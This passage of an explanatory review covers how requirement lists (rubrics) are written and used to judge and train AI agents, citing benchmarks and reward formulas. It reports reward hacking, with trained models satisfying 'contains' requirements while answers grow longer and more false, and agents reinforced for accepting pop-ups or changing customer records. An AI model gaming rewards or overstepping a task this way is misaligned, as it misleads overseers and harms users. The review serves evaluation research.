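| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The kind of requirement on the lists probably explains this. About 90% of the weight went to requirements that an answer contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to requirements that it be correct or leave something out. During training, the share of "contains" requirements that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

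A better judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker judge for the medical training, overall quality fell by 2.26 points, more than twice as much as with the stronger judge. The evidence that the lists caused the remaining loss is correlational, because the researchers did not, for instance, add more negative requirements and train again. They also ran each training set-up only once.

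The experiment also did not directly test agents that act in applications. But requirement lists for agents, too, mostly cover what must exist at the end. If accepting every pop-up gets an agent to the checkout faster, and the list has no item about unwanted subscriptions, training will reinforce accepting pop-ups along with completing the purchase.

Adding a penalty for the unwanted action is not always enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard reward as a weighted sum, in which wᵢ is the weight of a requirement, negative for a prohibited event, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that it holds:

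R = Σwᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights), limited to the range from 0 to 1

In such a sum, an agent can make up for a serious failure by meeting easier requirements. Suppose the refund task has four positive requirements with a weight of 1 each, and a weight of −1 for changing a customer's record. An agent that meets all four but changes an address gets (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. An agent that leaves the record alone but omits the summary also gets 0.75, so training treats the two runs as equally good. One alternative is to give credit for a group of requirements only if all of them hold. This stops one requirement from making up for another within the group, but gives no credit for partial progress.

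Other methods change the list itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the list at each training step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. This makes it harder to exploit the wording of any one item, but it cannot reward the model for attending to something that was never on the list. RubricArmor's own method repairs the list before training, which can help with a missing requirement only if the repair process identifies it.

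## Who writes the requirements

A requirement list can cover only what its author knew and thought to write down. The table compares six possible authors.

| Author | What the author knows | Cost | How the author errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who sets the task | What they want, including preferences they never wrote down | Minutes per task | Leaves out what seems obvious |
| A domain expert | The unwritten standards of the work | Skilled time for every task | Treats personal habits as requirements or overlooks valid routes |
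| An organisation with a policy | Which rules bind the agent | High at first, then low per task | States rules too broadly to test, so someone has to interpret them |
| A model that sees only the task | How similar tasks usually go | A few model calls | Adds requirements nobody set and misses unstated ones |
| A model that also sees the trajectory | What the agent did and what got in its way | A few model calls | Fits the list to the run |
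| A programmer | What software can read exactly | High per application, very low per run | Tests what is easy to read or looks in the wrong place |

Many tasks need requirements from more than one of these sources. In the refund task, the user sets the €500 limit, company policy adds the eligibility check, and an accountant would know to keep full bank details out of the summary. A programmer can then write code that adds up the payments.

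### General lists and lists for one task

Writing one list of requirements and using it for every task takes the least work. *Time to REFLECT* tested lists of this kind, which cover general qualities such as relevance and factual accuracy. The table shows, in percentage points, how using a list changed the share of inserted faults that each judge detected. The trajectory columns cover faults in reasoning.

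| Judge | Final report, read whole | Final report, in passages | Trajectory, read whole | Trajectory, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +4.0 | +8.6 | −2.9 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +25.0 | +7.9 | 0.0 | −12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6.0 | +20.5 | +14.2 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +20.0 | +33.7 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The lists helped every judge evaluate final reports, but they helped only GPT-5.4 evaluate trajectories, and only when it read the whole record at once. According to the researchers, this is because a judge using a list has to find evidence across many steps and keep several scores consistent, which weaker judges can't do reliably. Part of the gain on reports may come from the test counting ties as failures, because an average of several scores produces fewer ties than one overall score.

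*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) has a model write a separate list for each type of task. Each list names about five qualities and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. For software repair, the model listed understanding the issue, navigating the repository, correct code, test coverage and keeping the patch small. A judge then scores every step on every quality, rather than marking requirements as met or unmet.

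Ding measured how closely the scores followed expert rankings, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On web tasks, a generic list gave 0.51, a template written by hand for the domain gave 0.65, and a list the model wrote for the task gave 0.72. The full system reached 0.79 on web tasks, 0.74 on tasks that chain calls to online services, and 0.77 on coding, operating-system and database tasks. GPT-4 without a list scored 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62, in the same order.

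The full system's lead over GPT-4 probably overstates how much lists written for the task help. The system also filters out trajectories that score low on any one quality, which left only 61.5% of the pairs. Without the filter, its correlation on web tasks ranged from 0.71 to 0.75 across tests. A judge that used a generic list but made as many model calls as the full system reached 0.68, so the task-specific lists still seem to help.

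Writing the list is a small part of the work, because the system reuses it for every task of the same type. Applying it to an eight-step web run takes about 40 model calls. At the same rate, the refund run would take 600.

### Expert lists and model lists

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of requirements written by people with those written by models. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and general topics, each labelled with the answer people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no requirements for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most final lists have four to six items.

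Judges then had to pick the preferred answer. When they wrote their own lists, the best judges were right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the human lists, accuracy was 27 points higher. The models, prompts and settings were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that the lists caused the difference. Extra computation kept improving the results with human lists but soon stopped helping much with model-written ones.

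The researchers blame unstated requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often failed to work out conditions like these.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept hard pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also tested single answers, so the result may not apply directly to trajectories.

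They also define two measures that anyone can use to check a model's list against an expert's:

- **Rubric recall:** the share of the expert's items that the model's list covers.
- **Hallucination rate:** the share of the model's items that match nothing on the expert's list.

Suppose an expert writes six requirements for the refund task and a model writes five. Four of the model's requirements each match a different one of the expert's, and the fifth, a refund receipt in PDF format, matches none. Rubric recall is 4/6, or 67%, and the hallucination rate is 1/5, or 20%. The hallucination rate assumes that the expert's list is complete, so a valid requirement that the expert forgot also counts as a hallucination.

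Ding's results are more favourable to models. Five experts rated lists for 60 agent tasks on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Source of the list | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic list | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Template for the domain, written by hand | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Model, for the task | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Expert, for the task | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The model's lists came close to the experts' and beat the hand-written templates on every measure. They trailed the experts' lists most on completeness, sometimes omitting specialised criteria such as how the agent handles CAPTCHAs (tests that websites use to block automated visitors) or limits on how often it may call a service.

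Of the two studies, *RubricBench* is the better guide to whether a list of requirements works, at least on hard cases, because a missing requirement there can make the judge choose the wrong answer. Experts who rate a list, as in the other study, may not notice what is missing from it.

The reason to use models anyway is that experts are expensive. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset with expert-written lists can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. The investment-banking tasks described earlier had a median of 104 requirements each, and few companies could afford to have experts write that many for every new task. A reasonable compromise is for a model to draft the list and an expert to check it mainly for omissions.

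### Common faults in lists that models write

Rosset and colleagues had to correct several faults in model-written lists of requirements while building the Universal Verifier. The first was invented requirements, which they call phantom criteria. One task asked an agent to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The original list also included ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, and the agent failed with five of nine points. Under a corrected list, the same run passed with five of six points.

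The fix was to tell the model to include only what the task needs and never to grade information the user didn't request. This protects agents from unfair penalties, but a strict reading would also exclude the rest breaks on the walking tour. A better test is whether the user would reject the result without the item. Few people asking for songs would reject an answer for lacking a ticket price.

Overlapping items were another fault, because they can count one error twice, as in the earlier example of the invented subscription charges. The revised verifier grades each item by whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that point.

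In one run, the agent had to find which member of either of two boy bands had the longest surname, then look up that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The verifier deducted points for the choice but not for the later step, in which the agent correctly looked up the person it had chosen. The task still failed, because the verifier separately judges whether the user got what they asked for.

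The researchers estimate anecdotally that better lists produced about half of the gain in kappa, but the estimate depends on the order in which they happened to make their changes.

### Whether the author should see the run

In early versions of the Universal Verifier, a single model call wrote the list of requirements and scored the agent's run. The model tended to choose requirements that the agent had already met, or that described what the agent had done instead of what the task required, so a separate call now writes the list.

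Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, make the separation more formal. They judged 1,451 trajectories of simulated banking service in two passes:

1. A model writes a "task contract" with the user's goal, the people and accounts involved, the constraints, the required actions and the acceptable ways for the run to end. Its instructions forbid it to score the agent.
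2. The contract is then frozen. A second pass receives it with the trajectory, but not the agent's identity or the benchmark's score. It marks each item as satisfied, partial, failed, omitted or not exposed, and cites the turns that support the verdict. A program converts these verdicts into scores.

Each set of verdicts includes a digital fingerprint of the contract, so anyone can check that the contract didn't change between the two passes. Listing the acceptable endings also helps when requirements conflict, since the contract could accept a refund run in which the agent stops at €370 and asks what to do.

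Freezing the contract prevents the judge from changing the list to suit the run, but it doesn't make the list correct. Guo and colleagues had no independent human labels for measuring the accuracy of the contracts or the verdicts. Their scores predicted the benchmark's own results for unseen model families better than general ability tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.42. But this evidence is indirect, because the scores and the results came from the same trajectories.

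A fully frozen list can also be wrong because its author assumed something false, such as that a product is in stock. The Universal Verifier avoids this problem by allowing limited corrections after the run, which seem sound provided they depend on the conditions the agent faced and not on its choices. OS-Themis goes much further by selecting its milestones from the trajectory itself, which makes an independent reviewer more important.

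Another option is to show the author some runs, but not the one it will judge. Tkachenko and colleagues do this with written answers. Their system, Rubricon, collects example answers from a stronger and a weaker model and drafts five lists. It keeps the one whose requirements best separate the two models, then looks for gaps in four ways:

- It takes useful requirements from the four rejected drafts.
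- It breaks the task into explicit demands and adds any that the list doesn't cover.
- It writes deliberately bad answers and adds requirements for faults that the list would miss.
- It writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole list, then has a reviewer who sees only the task and the answer look for omissions.

The last step shows in advance part of what happens in training, where a model learns to satisfy the list and neglects everything else. It could be adapted for agents by telling an agent to meet every listed requirement and then looking for what it still got wrong.

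The system then removes requirements that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy, or that the weaker model meets clearly more often than the stronger one. For the second test, it calculates an "edge" for each requirement c:

e(c) = pass rate of the stronger model − pass rate of the weaker model

It deletes the requirement if e(c) is below −0.10. Rankings from the finished lists matched rankings from expert lists 9% more closely than the best other automatic method's rankings did.

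Applying this filter to agents could be harmful. Suppose a stronger agent makes the eligibility check in only three of five runs, skipping it in the others to save time, while a weaker agent makes it in all three of its runs. The edge is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the filter would delete a requirement that the company insists on. Rubricon also leaves out requirements from the rejected drafts if every example meets them. That makes sense for ranking models, but it could discard a ban that no agent has broken yet. Requirements set by the user or by a policy should therefore be exempt from both filters.

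### Requirements from regulations and policies

An organisation knows which rules its agents must follow, but someone still has to turn each rule into something a judge can check. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CXBENCH* for 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. They took their rules from published regulations and used institutions' own procedures only as a guide to how the work is done. Interpreting a company's internal policy poses much the same problem.

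They extracted 55 obligations, merged duplicates to get 53, and wrote a rule card for each. Each card gives the obligation's source, when it applies, what the agent must do, what evidence would show it did so, and how to check. Code checks conditions such as the order of events, and a language-model judge checks the meaning of what the agent said.

One card covers a US rule about disputed payments. If a customer reports a dispute orally and the bank wants written confirmation, the bank must say so at the time of the report and tell the customer where to send it. The benchmark checks that the agent gives this notice before asking the customer to confirm the draft of the dispute. This order is easy to check in a trajectory, but it differs slightly from the timing in the regulation.

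Three senior software-engineering experts reviewed every card and settled disagreements by discussion and voting. Their review should catch rules that are vague or impossible to test, but it is less likely to catch a misreading of the law. Yu and colleagues say that a failed check does not establish that an agent broke the law.

Seven models made 840 runs. Of these, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of the 582 (80.1%) failed at least one check on the process. Overly strict judging does not obviously explain these failures, because in a set of 120 runs the judge accepted the process in 33 and an expert accepted it in 27, by the published percentages. But the researchers had used those runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

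The choice of rules can affect scores far more than the choice of judge. In the benchmark's normal mode, the agent prepares a draft and the surrounding software submits it once the customer has confirmed it. GPT-5.4 passed both the outcome and process checks in 20.8% of these runs, but in only 0.8% of runs where the agent submitted forms itself. When the researchers rescored the latter runs without the checks on how the forms were submitted, the pass rate rose to 18.3%, so nearly all of the drop came from checks tied to the benchmark's own submission system.

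By comparison, replacing the judge with a newer model raised the overall pass rate on 720 runs from 13.9% to 14.7%. Anyone publishing a compliance score should therefore say which rules come from law, company policy or the design of the test, and report the results for each group separately.

### Repairing checks written in code

A requirement written as code is exact, but the code can still be wrong. In OpenComputer, the benchmark of desktop tasks described earlier, an AI agent programs the checks. For each application, it writes commands that read files, databases or settings, then tests the commands on realistic documents and on errors such as missing files. Each application has 17.7 of these commands on average.

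Wei and colleagues then looked for mistakes that the tests had missed. They had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks, then compared the code's verdict on each run with that of a language model that inspected the trajectory and the final state. The verdicts differed on at least one requirement in 159 runs. The code was wrong in 76 of those, or 17% of all runs.

A repair system fixed 68 of the 76 faults, 47 at the first attempt, 15 at the second and 6 at the third. It could change the code and its documentation, but not the recorded run, the task or the expected result, so it could not remove a disagreement by redefining success. On the 120 human-labelled runs described earlier, agreement with the code rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

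This method finds an error only when the code and the language model disagree. If both accept a file with the wrong contents, nothing prompts a repair. People still need to label a sample of runs to estimate how many errors remain.

Programmers may also favour requirements that are easy to code. To limit this, OpenComputer's task generator proposes realistic goals before it looks at which checks exist, and the programming agent then writes any new commands needed. Even so, the researchers left out the 17 tasks that code could not fully check, so the benchmark barely tests visual layout, however accurate the code is.

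### Whose reading prevails

Some instructions have more than one reasonable meaning. In the refund task, "March orders that came late" could mean orders placed in March or orders due in March. A careful author may choose one reading without noticing the other, and the judge will then fail an agent that chose differently.

Rosset and colleagues settle such cases by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they give the most weight to the user's main purpose. When a user asks for a restaurant booking through Resy, the researchers assume the user mainly wants a table and would accept a booking through OpenTable. They also assume most users would forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6.

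This standard is practical, but the "reasonable user" is still the evaluator's guess about a real one. For example, a user may have named a booking site because they have a gift card for it. The researchers partly allow for this by listing a switch of platforms without telling the user as an error in how the agent worked, even though the booking may count as a success.

When a task lacks essential information, the verifier accepts an agent that stops and asks. An agent that guesses passes only if the result matches what the user meant, so the user has the final say on what the task requires. This approach works only if the agent can reach the user during the run, which many benchmarks don't allow.

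Human labels also depend on how the labeler interprets the task. A Microsoft expert rechecked 30 runs that annotators for *AGENTREWARDBENCH* had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them under the Universal Verifier's guidelines. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. A judge that failed these 8 runs would be wrong according to the original labels and right according to the expert's. Some of the false acceptances and rejections in any test of a judge may therefore be disagreements about what the task meant.

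A shared list reduces such disagreements but doesn't remove them. The annotators hired through Browserbase saw the same criteria for each run before they judged it. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 on whether the task succeeded, but only 0.45 on whether the agent had worked well.

The wording of the task matters even when a model writes the list. When Ding altered 30 task descriptions, the correlation between the system's scores and people's fell by 0.04 to 0.06. The drop was modest, but Ding notes that someone could deliberately word a description to bias the evaluation.

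Whoever has the authority to set a requirement should also decide what it means. The user can say which orders count as March orders, but cannot waive the eligibility check, because the company imposed it. An expert can explain what a good summary normally contains. A model or programmer can point out an ambiguity but should not settle it silently. If there is nobody to ask, the fairest list of requirements allows either reasonable reading, as long as the agent states which one it used.

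### An automated researcher

Someone also has to design the instructions that tell a model how to write and apply the lists. For the Universal Verifier, one expert did this over three weeks and 32 experiments, producing about 2,000 lines of prompts and 3,000 lines of code. Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, could do the same work.

In the first test, they deleted the prompts but kept the code. The agent had to write new prompts that raised kappa on the 140 runs labelled at Microsoft, and the system reversed any change that increased false acceptances. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying answers from the test runs into the prompts. After about a day, kappa levelled off near 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert.

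The researchers describe this as roughly 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although the ratio of those two kappas is closer to 80%. The time saving is also less impressive than it sounds, because the agent started with the expert's code and a written account of the expert's design principles, both products of the original three weeks.

After seeing the verifier reject many runs over trivial points, the expert added a general rule that separates minor faults from critical ones, whereas the agent mostly adjusted thresholds or wording to fix individual cases. The expert's broader changes produced the largest gains, which suggests that people are most useful for deciding what should count as a failure.

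In the second test, the agent started from the expert's best prompts and raised kappa above the highest value the expert had reached. Its most effective change was to show the final judge the score from the requirement list. If that score was 95% or higher, the judge had to name a specific critical problem to fail the run. Another change required each item to test exactly what the task required. For instance, the number of people who work remotely is different from the number of remote jobs advertised.

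This second result may be partly due to luck. With identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 between trials, partly because the model wrote different lists each time. The system rejected one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then accepted the same set two trials later, after a repeat measurement showed that the earlier score had been unusually high. A single trial on 140 runs is too noisy to show whether a small change to the instructions produces better lists.
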